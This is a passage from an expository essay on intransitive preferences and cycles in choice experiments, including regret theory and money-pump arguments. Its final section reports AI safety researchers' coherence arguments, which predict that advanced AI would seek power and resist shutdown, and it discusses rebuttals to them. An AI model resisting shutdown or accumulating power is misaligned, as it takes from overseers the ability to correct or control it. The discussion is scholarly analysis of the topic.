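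Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober had avoided this imbalance in 2014 by comparing WST and the mixture model only with the unrestricted baseline. Ranyard and colleagues report that the comparison gave strong evidence against WST for six of Tversky's eight subjects and against the triangle inequality for three. Iverson later reanalysed the same data with Jay Myung and George Karabatsos, using a Bayesian method the three had published in 2005. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez, they concluded that the data do violate WST.

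| Analysis of Tversky's eight subjects | Violate WST | Violate the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, original significance test | 5 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, conservative correction | 1 | not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, significance test | not tested | 1, with another borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, more accurate correction | 3 | not tested |
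| Ranyard and colleagues, best-supported model | 6 | 3 |

The three significance tests of WST give different counts because each used a different distribution. The gap between three and six violations of WST arises instead because a significance test rejects transitivity only if the data would be very surprising were it true, whereas a Bayes factor treats neither model as the default. For Subject 4, for example, the significance test does not reject WST (p = .15), but the choices are almost four times more probable under the unrestricted model than under WST, and nearly 200 times more probable under the additive difference model than under the unrestricted one.

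The success of the additive difference model also matters for prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Tversky later developed with Daniel Kahneman. Prospect theory can explain a cycle by assuming that people discard small differences before evaluating the gambles. But it then gives each gamble a separate value, so it cannot describe people who weigh differences gradually. Direct evidence of such weighing is scarce. When Montgomery asked people to think aloud, only one participant clearly described weighing a lower chance of winning against a higher payoff.

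All four replications used gambles. Tversky did not return to his experiment with college applicants, and none of these analyses tests whether its results hold up.

### Using response times

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option than when they are nearly indifferent. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses this pattern to separate preferences from noise without assuming a particular model of either.

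Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a person chooses x over y when v(x,y) plus some random noise is positive. The term v(x,y) is the strength of the person's preference for x over y, and v(y,x) = −v(x,y). In an ordinary utility model, v(x,y) equals u(x) − u(y), which makes preferences transitive. They drop this restriction, so v(x,y), v(y,z) and v(z,x) can all be positive. The noise can differ from pair to pair and can be lopsided, as long as it averages zero.

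Lopsided noise can make a person choose the less preferred option most of the time. Suppose someone slightly prefers y, with v(x,y) = −0.1. The noise is +0.5 in 60 percent of choices and −0.75 in the other 40 percent, which averages zero. The total is +0.4 or −0.85, so the person chooses x 60 percent of the time despite preferring y. If such noise affects one pair among three options, the majority choices can form a cycle even though the person's preferences are transitive, and collecting more choices will not remove it.

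Response times can expose the error. If people decide faster when the total is further from zero, this person will choose y quickly and x slowly. The method, which builds on a result that Alós-Ferrer and other colleagues published in 2021, therefore counts x as preferred only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y, and more often for some limits. The person's momentary leanings towards x then outweigh those towards y on average, whatever the shape of the noise. A cycle counts as genuine only if every preference in it meets this test.

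This also helps with cycles like that of Jim's first adviser. Suppose that each day the second-nearest place is one minute further away than the nearest, and the farthest one minute further still. She chooses the alumni centre over the library on Monday and Friday, when it is one minute nearer, and the library on Wednesday, when it is two minutes nearer. If she decides faster when the difference is larger, her fastest choices between the two are for the library, although she chooses the alumni centre more often. The same is true of the other two pairs, so her majority cycle would not count as genuine.

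Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets, one from Kalenscher and colleagues and one that Davis-Stober, Nicholas Brown and Cavagnaro published in 2015. They first ran a rougher check, counting how many violations of WST involved only fast choices. They called a choice fast if the person's average time for that pair was below the person's median for all choices.

| Data set | Possible cycles | Average violations of WST per person | Violations involving only fast choices |
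|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues | 95 | 19.5 | 54% |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 306 | 47.2 | 90% |

If about half of a person's choices are fast and speed is unrelated to cycles, at most about one cycle in eight should involve only fast choices. The observed shares are much higher, so near-indifference is a poor explanation for many of these violations. These shares are not estimates of how many cycles are genuine, because the full method sets a stricter condition for every pair. With that method, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations in both data sets reflect cyclic preferences.

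In the most frequent cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs one at a time but reversed them when they faced the whole change at once. In one example, people repeatedly give up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much lower chance of winning to get the money back. This is the reverse of Tversky's cycle, and we would expect it from someone who ignores small differences in payoff rather than in probability. By contrast, all the cycles that the simplified additive difference model describes in Tversky's data and the four replications run in the same direction as Tversky's.

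The conclusion depends on the assumption that a fast choice reflects a strong preference. This is plausible when people weigh up the options, but less so when they follow a simple rule. Someone who sees two discs as equal may immediately take the larger payoff, and someone with no preference may break every tie the same way without thinking. Both would choose quickly and consistently, so their choices would be classed as strong preferences, although the first person has misjudged the probabilities and the second is indifferent.

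## Other ways a cycle can arise

Besides ignoring small differences, people may produce a cycle by giving large differences extra weight, by asking only which option is more likely to give the better result, or by judging each pair of options by a different standard. An experimenter can also accidentally produce one by printing the same bet in two ways.

### Anticipated regret

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, assumes that people choosing between two bets think about how they will feel if the other bet would have paid more. Suppose both bets depend on the same events, and event j has probability pⱼ. If bet x pays xⱼ in that event and bet y pays yⱼ, the person prefers x to y when

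p₁Ψ(x₁, y₁) + p₂Ψ(x₂, y₂) + … + pₙΨ(xₙ, yₙ) > 0.

Ψ(xⱼ, yⱼ) measures how much better it is to have chosen x than y if event j happens. It is negative when y pays more, and Ψ(y, x) = −Ψ(x, y). The formula works like the additive difference model, but regret theory also assumes regret aversion, which means that large differences count disproportionately. For any amounts a > b > c,

Ψ(a, c) > Ψ(a, b) + Ψ(b, c).

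If the two sides were always equal, the theory would reduce to expected utility theory and cycles would be impossible.

Three bets on one roll of a die show how regret aversion can produce a cycle:

| Bet | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| y | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| z | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Let Ψ be the square of the difference in pounds, with a minus sign for a disadvantage. Bet x pays £10 less than y on the first two events and £20 more on the third, so the sum is (−100 − 100 + 400)/3, or about 67. Comparing y with z, and z with x, also gives two disadvantages of £10 and one advantage of £20. The sum is positive each time, so the person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Yet each bet offers £10, £20 and £30 with equal probability, so anyone who values a bet only by its prizes and their probabilities is indifferent among the three. If each bet had its own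 die, regret theory would imply indifference too.

Loomes and Sugden thought regret could explain a well-known puzzle called preference reversal. People often put a higher price on a long shot than on a bet with a smaller but likelier prize, and then choose the likelier one. Suppose someone values the long shot at more than £4 and the likely bet at less than £4. If those prices reflect preferences, this person prefers the long shot to £4, £4 to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot, which is a cycle. But people may also set prices in a different way from how they choose. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, therefore asked only for choices. One of their ten sets of bets depended on a numbered ticket in a sealed envelope:

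| Bet | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| Likely bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure thing | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Regret theory allows only one direction of cycle here. Suppose someone preferred the long shot to the likely bet, the likely bet to the sure thing, and the sure thing to the long shot. The sums for all three preferences would be positive, and so would their total. For tickets 61–100 the terms cancel, which leaves

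0.3[Ψ(18, 8) + Ψ(8, 4) − Ψ(18, 4)] + 0.3[Ψ(8, 4) + Ψ(4, 0) − Ψ(8, 0)].

Regret aversion makes both brackets negative, so nobody whose preferences fit the theory can have this cycle. The opposite cycle is possible, in which a person prefers the likely bet to the long shot, the sure thing to the likely bet, and the long shot to the sure thing.

Each of the 200 participants answered questions about five sets of bets and played one of their choices for real money. They could look through all the questions first and go back to change answers. Even so, between 14 and 29 percent of responses were cycles, depending on the set. Across all the sets, 17 percent of responses formed the cycle that regret theory predicts and 3.5 percent formed the opposite one. Ninety-eight people had cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 had them only in the opposite direction, and 72 had none.

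### The same bet printed in two ways

The layout of the printed questions may also explain the cycle. The likely bet's £8 appeared in two columns, for tickets 1–30 and 31–60, when the alternative was the long shot, but in a single column for tickets 1–60 when the alternative was the sure thing. People tend to give a prize more weight when they see it twice, an effect psychologists call event splitting. This would make the likely bet look better against the long shot than against the sure thing.

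Suppose a person values £4, £8 and £18 at 100, 190 and 360 points, and gives a 30 percent chance a weight of 0.3 but a 60 percent chance a weight of only 0.5. The long shot, a 30 percent chance of £18, is then worth 108 points, and the sure £4 is worth 100. The likely bet, a 60 percent chance of £8, is worth 95 points when shown as a single event but 114 when split into two 30 percent events (0.3 × 190 twice). If the likely bet is split when compared with the long shot but not when compared with the sure £4, the person takes the likely bet over the long shot, the sure £4 over the likely bet, and the long shot over the sure £4. This is the regret cycle, but the person feels no regret and would rank the bets consistently if each were always presented the same way.

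Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, ran four experiments to separate these explanations. They again found the asymmetry between the two cycles and concluded that event splitting did not cause it. Cycles were less frequent and the asymmetry was smaller when they described the bets separately instead of in a table of shared events.

Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, was not convinced, because Starmer and Sugden had shown the different displays to different groups. The groups answered differently even when the question and the display were identical, so a difference in attitudes to risk could have hidden an effect of event splitting. Humphrey showed every version to the same 80 people, using three sets of prizes and probabilities. These are the averages:

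| How the likely bet's prize appeared | Regret cycle | Opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Split in one choice, whole in the other | 16% | 2% |
| Split in both choices | 11% | 0% |
| Whole in both choices | 10% | 1% |

Event splitting may explain some of the cycles in the first row, although only one of the differences between displays was significant for any single set. It cannot explain why the regret cycle remained much more common than the opposite one in the other two rows. Humphrey concluded that regret theory, together with some effect of the display, fitted the results best.

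Event splitting can produce a different cycle when one bet is obviously worse than another. For example, a 20 percent chance of £14 is obviously better than a bet with a 10 percent chance of £14 and a 10 percent chance of £13.90, so people who see them side by side should choose the first. But they may give the second bet's two prizes more weight in total than the first bet's single prize, and so prefer the second bet to a sure amount that they prefer to the first. The original version of prospect theory allows such cycles because it assumes that people discard obviously worse options before they evaluate the rest. *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* reports strong experimental evidence of the cycle that prospect theory predicts.

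### Slips and tailor-made bets

Loomes and colleagues argued that random error should produce both directions of cycle equally often, but this is true only if people's rankings are evenly spread. Someone who ranks the sure thing first, the likely bet second and the long shot last will produce the regret cycle after one error, in the choice between the sure thing and the long shot, but the opposite cycle only after two. In their data this ranking was by far the most common response, at 37 percent.

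Slips cannot explain the whole pattern if people make them equally often on every pair. To produce as many cycles as Loomes and colleagues found, people would then have to slip about 29 percent of the time. At that rate, at most 71 percent of the cycles would go in the regret direction, whatever the true rankings, but 83 percent did. Transitive preferences could still account for the results if people slip more often when comparing the long shot with the sure thing than on the other two pairs. The experiment cannot rule this out because nobody answered the same question twice.

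Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, did repeat the questions, using similar bets such as a 50 percent chance of $100, a 90 percent chance of $50, and $37 for sure. Each of 127 students answered every question four times, twice with the bets in reverse order, and 162 people recruited online answered each question twice. Cycles made up only 3 to 7 percent of the students' answers to this set in any one round. Almost nobody repeated a cycle, and a model in which everyone has transitive preferences fitted the data.

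This is good evidence that error explains cycles among bets of this kind, but it is weaker evidence against regret theory. Birnbaum and Schmidt were mainly testing two other theories, which predict the opposite cycle. They described each bet by its own set of tickets and did not say what one bet would have paid when the other won, which a person who follows regret theory needs to know. Starmer and Sugden had already found that cycles are less frequent when bets appear separately.

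A direct test of regret theory has to keep the events shared and also suit the bets to the person. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, did both with 54 students in Rotterdam. They first found, for each student, a series of money amounts x₀ to x₅ that were equally spaced in utility. To find x₁, they raised the prize in one event above x₀ until the increase exactly made up for a fixed loss in another event. They then raised it above x₁ until it made up for the same loss again, which gave x₂, and so on. From these amounts they built bets on three equally likely events:

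| Bet | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| y | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| z | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

Bet x is two steps better than y in the first event and one step worse in each of the others. The same is true of y against z and of z against x, though the two-step advantage falls in a different event. As with the die, anyone who gives large differences extra weight should prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Someone who follows expected utility theory should be indifferent, so even slight regret aversion is enough to produce a cycle.

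Baillon and colleagues found few cycles, and could not reject the hypothesis that those were random errors. Prospect theory, which allows for other departures from expected utility but keeps preferences transitive, predicted the students' choices better than regret theory did. A small error in measuring one step would favour one bet over the others, which could hide a weak effect of regret but is less likely to hide a strong one. If regret had caused most of the cycles in the 1991 experiment, bets designed for each person should have produced more cycles.

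### Choosing the more likely winner

Instead of asking how much more one bet might pay, a person could ask only which bet will probably pay more. This can also lead to a cycle. Consider three dice:

- The likely die has a 4 on four faces and a 1 on two.
- The sure die has a 3 on every face.
- The long-shot die has a 5 on two faces and a 2 on four.

The likely die beats the sure die when it shows a 4, which happens two thirds of the time. The sure die beats the long-shot die when the long-shot die shows a 2, which also happens two thirds of the time. The long-shot die beats the likely die with probability 5/9, because it wins if it shows a 5 (1/3) or if it shows a 2 while the likely die shows a 1 (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). Each die therefore probably beats one of the others and probably loses to the third.

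Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described this paradox in 1959. If the likely die shows its 4 and the long-shot die shows its 2 with the same probability p, then the first two dice in the cycle each win with probability p, and the long-shot die wins with probability 1 − p². The three winning probabilities are equal when p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8 percent. For any three independent lotteries in a cycle, at least one of the winning probabilities is no higher than this.

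Someone who earns a bonus only if their investment beats a rival's should choose the investment more likely to win. Like the majority rule of May's students, this rule ignores the size of an advantage, so it is the reverse of regret aversion. On the bets in the first table, it leads to choosing y over x, z over y, and x over z, the opposite of the regret cycle. Birnbaum (2020) notes that the two theories also predict opposite cycles for lotteries like the three dice.

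In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used the paradox to design lotteries that might produce cycles among people with no reason to care about beating anything. They gave 100 Warwick undergraduates ten such sets of three lotteries, plus a control set, and asked about every pair twice. They showed each lottery as three equally likely prizes. The most cycles came from the three lotteries that Birnbaum later reused in dollars: a likely bet with a top prize of £15, a sure £10, and a long shot with a top prize of £27.

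On average, 26.5 percent of responses to the ten sets were cycles, with a range of 18 to 59 percent across sets. The control set produced 6 percent. Depending on the set, between 30 and 85 percent of the students gave a cyclic response at least once, and all 100 did so in at least one set. These figures are less impressive given that coin flips would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time and, with 20 chances each, would give nearly every student at least one.

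The repeated answers are more informative. In 366 of 1,000 cases, students gave the same answers to all three pairs in both rounds, and 117 of these cases were cycles. Coin flips would have produced about 31 repeated cycles. The half of the students who changed their answers least had about 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the rest. If slips were the cause, one would expect the more consistent half to have had fewer.

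In the set with the £27 prize, 26 students repeated a cycle and only five repeated a transitive pattern, which is especially hard to explain by error. People with transitive preferences who choose wrongly less than half the time on each pair should, on average, repeat transitive patterns at least as often as cycles. But a modest change in the prizes removed most of the cycles. When Butler and Pogrebna lowered the long shot's smaller prize to £3, raised the likely bet's to £5 and increased the top prize to £30, the number of cycles fell from 119 to 42 out of 200.

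Few of the students seem to have been choosing the more likely winner. Choosing that way produces cycles in one direction, and cycles in the opposite direction, which regret theory predicts, were almost three times as common. So the paradox helped Butler and Pogrebna find lotteries that produce cycles, but it doesn't explain most of the cycles they found.

### When each pair sets its own standard

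Butler and Pogrebna also considered whether changing but transitive rankings could explain the cycles. Besides choosing between pairs, students ranked all three lotteries in a set together. Under a mixture model, anyone who currently ranks the sure thing first of the three must also rank it above the long shot, so the sure thing should come first among three no more often than it beats the long shot in a pair. In the set with the £27 prize, students chose the sure thing over the long shot 35.5 percent of the time, but ranked it first among the three 48.5 percent of the time.

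Butler and Pogrebna take this as evidence of intransitive preferences, but adding the likely bet may instead have changed how students judged the long shot and the sure thing. The mixture model does not allow for this, because it assumes that a person is equally likely to hold a given ranking whichever options are on the screen. In this set, students chose the long shot over the sure thing 129 times, and they reversed 97 of those choices when they ranked all three options. Inconsistency alone would explain far fewer reversals, since students repeated about 68 percent of their choices between pairs.

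Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie developed this idea in 2015 for choices between pairs. People often do not know how to evaluate an unfamiliar option, and the alternative next to it gives them a clue. Different pairs give different clues, so a person may reasonably use a different standard for each.

Suppose a buyer compares water filters by price and an unfamiliar purity score. Filter y scores one point more than x and costs £4 more. Filter z scores one point more than y and costs another £4. The buyer does not know whether one point is a lot, so they use the gap between the two filters being compared as a clue to how much filters usually vary. If the gap is one point, they value a point at £5. If the gap is two points, scores seem to vary more widely, so a point seems less important and they value it at £3. The buyer therefore takes y over x and z over y, because each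 time they pay £4 more for a point they value at £5. But they take x over z, because z's two extra points are worth £6 to them and cost £8.

At every choice this buyer has a transitive ranking of all three filters. The ranking is z, y, x when a point is worth £5 and x, y, z when it is worth £3. Yet the choices form a cycle every time, which violates the triangle inequality by the largest possible amount. The inequality holds for a mixture of transitive rankings only if the mixture is the same for every pair. A violation can therefore mean that different pairs gave the person different information, even if the person's preferences were never cyclic. Butler and Pogrebna report that an experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues produced clear violations of the inequality.

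The standard can also change for reasons other than information. A guest may prefer a large apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but choose the small apple over the large one when only those two are left, to avoid seeming greedy. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit include rules with an ethical justification among the situations where even a reflective person might choose in a cycle, although they mainly have in mind choices made by or for groups.

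### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in which options should produce cycles, in which direction, and in what an experimenter could do to remove them.

| Explanation | Options that should produce a cycle | Direction for a long shot, a likely bet and a sure thing | What should happen when options appear separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Bets on the same events | Likely over long shot, sure over likely, long shot over sure | Fewer cycles, because it is harder to see what the other bet would have paid |
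| Event splitting | Bets whose prizes appear once in one choice and twice in another | Same as regret in the 1991 display | No cycles if every bet always looks the same |
| More likely winner | Bets that often win by a little and sometimes lose by a lot | Opposite to regret | Cycles remain if people can still judge which bet will probably pay more |
| Pair-specific standards | Unfamiliar options | Depends on what each pair suggests | Cycles remain if people still see two options at a time, but should disappear if they know the full range beforehand |

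The direction of the cycle is the easiest of these to check, and it counts against the more-likely-winner rule as a general explanation. It does not distinguish regret from event splitting, so Humphrey had to vary the display. The cause is harder to identify in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment. They printed every lottery as three prizes in every choice, so event splitting cannot be the cause. The lotteries were also independent, so students could not tell from a shared event what they would have missed. A student could still have compared the two lists prize by prize, as if they depended on the same event, which would be a form of regret. Or the student could have used a pair-specific standard, judging the long shot by its top prize when the alternative was a sure £10 and by its odds when the alternative was the likely bet. Both lead to the cycle that most of these students showed.

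## Whether intransitive preferences are irrational, and what follows for capable agents

Most of the students Tversky tested thought that preferences should be transitive, even those whose own choices formed cycles. The best-known argument for this view is the money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences accepts each trade in a series and ends up with the option it started with and less money. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. Some AI researchers have used the same argument to predict how capable artificial agents will behave. How such agents will behave is a separate question from whether cycles are irrational, because an agent might do well in practice with preferences that a philosopher would call irrational.

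### The dean's offers

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the argument with the jobs that Davidson and colleagues imagined for Mr. S. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one and the associate one to the assistant one, but would take the better-paid assistant professorship over the full one. Suppose he holds the full professorship contract. For $20, the dean will exchange it for the assistant professorship. For another $20, the dean will exchange that for the associate professorship, and for a third $20 Mr. S. can have the full professorship back. He prefers the new contract each time, so he pays. He ends up with his first contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

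To conclude from this that cyclic preferences are irrational, one needs five premises:

1. The agent's preferences form a strict cycle.
2. The agent will pay a little for each option it prefers.
3. Someone offers the trades one after another.
4. The agent judges each trade by itself, without looking ahead.
5. Accepting a sure loss shows that something is wrong with the agent's preferences.

Tversky's data do not show that the first two premises hold for his subjects. He made them choose one gamble from each pair but never asked them to pay to exchange one for another. A student who took the larger payoff only to break a tie between neighbouring gambles could have chosen in a cycle without being willing to pay a cent to exchange one for the other. But the second premise is hard to deny for people whose preferences are strict. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one option to another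 must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay some small enough price for it.

The third premise requires someone to arrange the trades. Tversky's car buyer accepts small extras that raise the price from $2,089 to $2,593, then prefers the basic car, and so has gone most of the way round a cycle. The dealer could complete it by offering to take back the $504 worth of accessories for $484. A buyer who prefers the basic car by more than $20 will accept, and will have paid $2,109 for a $2,089 car. Dealers have little reason to do this when they can let the buyer drive home in the expensive car. The buyer is then worse off by their own standards without completing the cycle.

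Tversky pointed out another problem with intransitive preferences, which arises even if nobody takes the agent's money. Suppose a committee prefers applicant x to y, y to z, and z to x, and chooses by comparing two applicants and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with x and y, x wins and then loses to z. Whichever pair it starts with, the applicant left out of the first comparison wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

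### An agent that looks ahead

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse one. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz uses backward induction, reasoning from the last choice back to the first, to work out what such a person would do.

If Mr. S. reached the third offer, he would exchange the associate professorship for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to the full professorship with $60 less, while refusing it would leave him with the assistant professorship and $20 less. He prefers the latter, so, foreseeing this, he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. He has paid $20 for a job he prefers to the one he had, which is not a loss by his standards. In the original story he lost money only because the dean knew which offers were coming and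 he did not, and even a perfectly rational person can lose money to someone better informed.

In 1997, Rabinowicz found a way to make the pump work against foresight. Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers, and repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses. What Mr. S. ends up with then depends only on how many offers he accepts:

| Offers accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full professorship |
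| 1 | Assistant professorship, $20 less |
| 2 | Associate professorship, $40 less |
| 3 | Full professorship, $60 less |

Mr. S. prefers each result to the one above it. At the last offer, accepting moves him down one row, so he will accept. At the second offer, he knows he will accept the last one whatever he does now, so accepting this one also moves him down one row. The same is true of the first offer, where he is in effect choosing between three trades and two. He accepts all three offers and loses $60, although he foresaw everything. Refusing an offer doesn't help him, because the dean will make it again.

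This reasoning assumes that Mr. S. would still expect himself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. But he can reach some of the later offers only by refusing one he should have accepted, and someone who had just done that might well doubt that his next choice would be rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore designed a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of offers (*A simpler, more compelling money pump with foresight*, 2020).

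In Mr. S.'s version of this pump, the dean first offers to let him keep the full professorship and hear no more offers if he pays $20. If he refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship for free. If he refuses that too, the dean offers him the assistant professorship for free. By refusing all three offers, he would keep the full professorship and pay nothing.

At the third offer, however, he would take the assistant professorship. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate one. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $20 for the full professorship he already has and becoming an associate professor. He prefers to pay.

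Here Mr. S. needs to trust his own rationality only at points he could reach without making a mistake. Suppose he could reach the third offer without making one. He would then take the assistant professorship, and since he could foresee this at the second offer, refusing the associate professorship was a mistake after all. By the same argument one step earlier, refusing the first offer is also a mistake. Gustafsson adds that if adding a penny to every option would not change Mr. S.'s preferences, a longer series of offers could make him pay more than $1,000,000.

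Mr. S. arguably did nothing wrong, because paying $20 was the best he could do given how he would choose later. Gustafsson accepts this and blames the preferences instead, because they are why Mr. S. cannot rely on himself to keep the full professorship for free. Mr. S. could also claim that a job he has paid to keep is a different option from the same job kept for free, but if every such redescription is allowed, any cycle can be removed.

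### Keeping to a plan

Mr. S. could avoid even this pump by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then doing so. The philosopher Ned McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice, in 1990. The difficulty is that, at the third offer, Mr. S. has to turn down a job he prefers to his own.

Gustafsson considers several accounts of how he might manage this and rejects them all:

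- Mr. S. may still prefer the assistant professorship and refuse it anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already reflects everything Mr. S. cares about, including any value he places on keeping to plans.
- Adopting the plan may change his preferences, so that he no longer wants the assistant professorship. But then he has escaped the pump by giving up his cycle, which is what the argument recommended.
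- The plan may make him unable to accept. In that case he had an extra option at the start, that of tying his own hands, which was not part of the original problem.
- He may have come to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson sees no reason why a past decision should matter to him once the considerations behind it no longer apply.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic. He denies that resolute choice changes the problem, because a resolute person still faces each offer as it comes and could give in. People have this self-control to different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones, and can improve it with practice. But he does not think rationality requires it, because someone who cannot control their future choices can still choose rationally at each moment, given that limitation.

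A resolute person also needs an outcome worth planning for. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still make a justified choice when all the options are available together, and vicious if they cannot. Someone with a vicious cycle therefore has no justified plan to stick to. Butler and Pogrebna's students could rank three lotteries together even when their choices between pairs formed a cycle, so their cycles may have been benign.

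### What a sure loss shows

Rabinowicz thinks his money pump works, but he does not think it proves that cyclic preferences are irrational. His reason is that we can judge preferences by the grounds for them as well as by their consequences. A person who compares options on several attributes may have good grounds for each preference in a cycle. The economist Paul Anand had already denied in 1993 that being open to exploitation shows irrationality.

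He supports this with a case about beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her by tomorrow into giving a hypothesis a probability of 1/2, when the evidence supports 3/4. Today a bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing does not happen.

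If it does not happen, she loses the $1. If it does, she gains $4 on the first bet, but the bookmaker then offers to buy back the second for $10, which now seems fair to her, and she loses $5 on it. Either way she is $1 poorer. Foreseeing this will not prevent the loss if the bookmaker will offer her the same final deal whatever she does today and adds a small reward to each bet. Yet she may be right to distrust her future judgement, so the certain loss does not show that her present beliefs are irrational.

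Rabinowicz admits that this case differs from a preference cycle, because the woman expects her judgement to get worse, while Mr. S. expects his preferences to stay the same. He therefore adds the case of a married couple with shared savings. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while the husband prefers z to y. If the couple starts with x, a trader can charge the wife to swap x for y, then the husband to swap y for z, and then the wife to swap z for x. The couple loses money, though neither of them has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational choice. Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times is in a similar position, because rationality governs each decision and not the whole series. The comparison seems to fit someone whose preferences change over time better than it fits Mr. S., who has all three preferences at once.

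Gustafsson defends the fifth premise with the principle that there is no luck in being rational. On this principle, preferences that would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely, are irrational in every situation. He is not trying to show that transitive preferences are useful or that cycles are likely to cause harm.

Tversky asked whether his subjects' choices were "necessarily irrational" and answered, "We tend to doubt it." He thought that judging a method of choice required considering how much effort it takes and how often people make errors when they use it. Comparing options attribute by attribute might then be more useful than scoring each one separately, even though it sometimes produces cycles. People who use this shortcut assume that the world is not designed to exploit it, an assumption that Tversky's experiments deliberately violated.

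Tversky's gambles show that the shortcut can cost little. Someone who takes the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles gives up between 6 and 13 cents in expected value each time. If they choose the higher probability between a and e, they avoid giving up about 38 cents, the largest difference in expected value between any two of the gambles. Someone who always chose the higher payoff would have transitive preferences but lower expected winnings.

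Tversky and Gustafsson can therefore both be right. A shortcut may serve someone well throughout their life and still fail Gustafsson's test, because some possible series of offers could be used to exploit them. Tversky also cited Kenneth MacCrimmon's 1965 study of business executives as evidence that people who see cycles in their own preferences tend to change their choices to remove them. This suggests that people regard their cycles as errors, but they may need to correct only the ones they notice.

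### The argument applied to artificial agents

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that an AI system must maximise expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without any benefit, and that a system that could improve itself would have a reason to remove them. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that many different theorems lead to the conclusion that an agent that does not defeat its own aims will look as if it has consistent utilities and probabilities. AI safety researchers call these coherence arguments, and many of them inferred that advanced AI would acquire power and resist being shut down in pursuit of its goals.

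Because these researchers are making a prediction, their final premise has to be that the losses, or the risk of them, are large enough that developers, competition or the agent itself will remove the cause. Gustafsson's final premise requires only a possible situation in which the agent loses money.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people usually cite do not support even the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from conditions such as completeness and transitivity, and has nothing to do with losing resources. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some available alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

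Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none after a dollar is added to the egg. They cannot be indifferent, because an extra dollar would then make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Someone with a gap could exchange the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Neither exchange goes against their preferences, but together they cost a dollar.

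Such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to exchange the album for the egg alone. This refusal does not go against its preferences, since it did not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that, if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy never requires it to choose against its preferences. An agent can therefore be immune to this kind of exploitation without having complete preferences, and so without being an expected utility maximiser.

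The policy works less well for an agent with cyclic preferences. In the pump where the dean first asks for $20, Mr. S. has already turned down the associate professorship when he hears the third offer. He prefers that job to the assistant professorship, so the policy forbids him to take the assistant professorship. He keeps his full professorship and pays nothing, but he has to refuse a job he prefers to the one he has. For him, the policy is a form of resolute choice, with all the difficulties that Gustafsson raises.

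Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in reply to Thornley. Suppose the amount an agent will pay for a change depends only on what it has now and what it would get. If it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it must demand payment to move from z back to x. Otherwise it would lose money over the full cycle. Shah called this a coherence theorem. Thornley accepted the result but noted that it rules out only strict cycles, leaving room for preferential gaps and for intransitive indifference, like that of the coffee drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar. The theorem also assumes that the agent does not look ahead, since the agent's price depends only on the current exchange.

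If an agent has a finite number of options and no cycles in its strict preferences, one can still number the options so that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. But some options will have different numbers even though the agent has no preference between them, so predictions based on the numbers may include choices that the agent has no disposition to make.

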